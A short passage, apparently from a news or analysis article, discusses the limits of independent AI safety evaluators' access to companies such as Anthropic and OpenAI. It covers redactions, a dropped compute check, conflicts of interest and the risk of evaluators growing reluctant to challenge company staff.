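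The evaluators still depend on the companies for access. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Pistillo and colleagues report that in the most extensive independent assessment so far, most of the decisive evidence was redacted, and a planned check of the computing power devoted to safety was dropped partway through. Their employer, Apollo, is one of OpenAI's evaluators, so it has an interest in wider access. Evaluators who work beside company staff for years may also become less willing to challenge them, as seems to happen with directors who have ties to a chief executive. Regulators could plant flaws to test the evaluators too.
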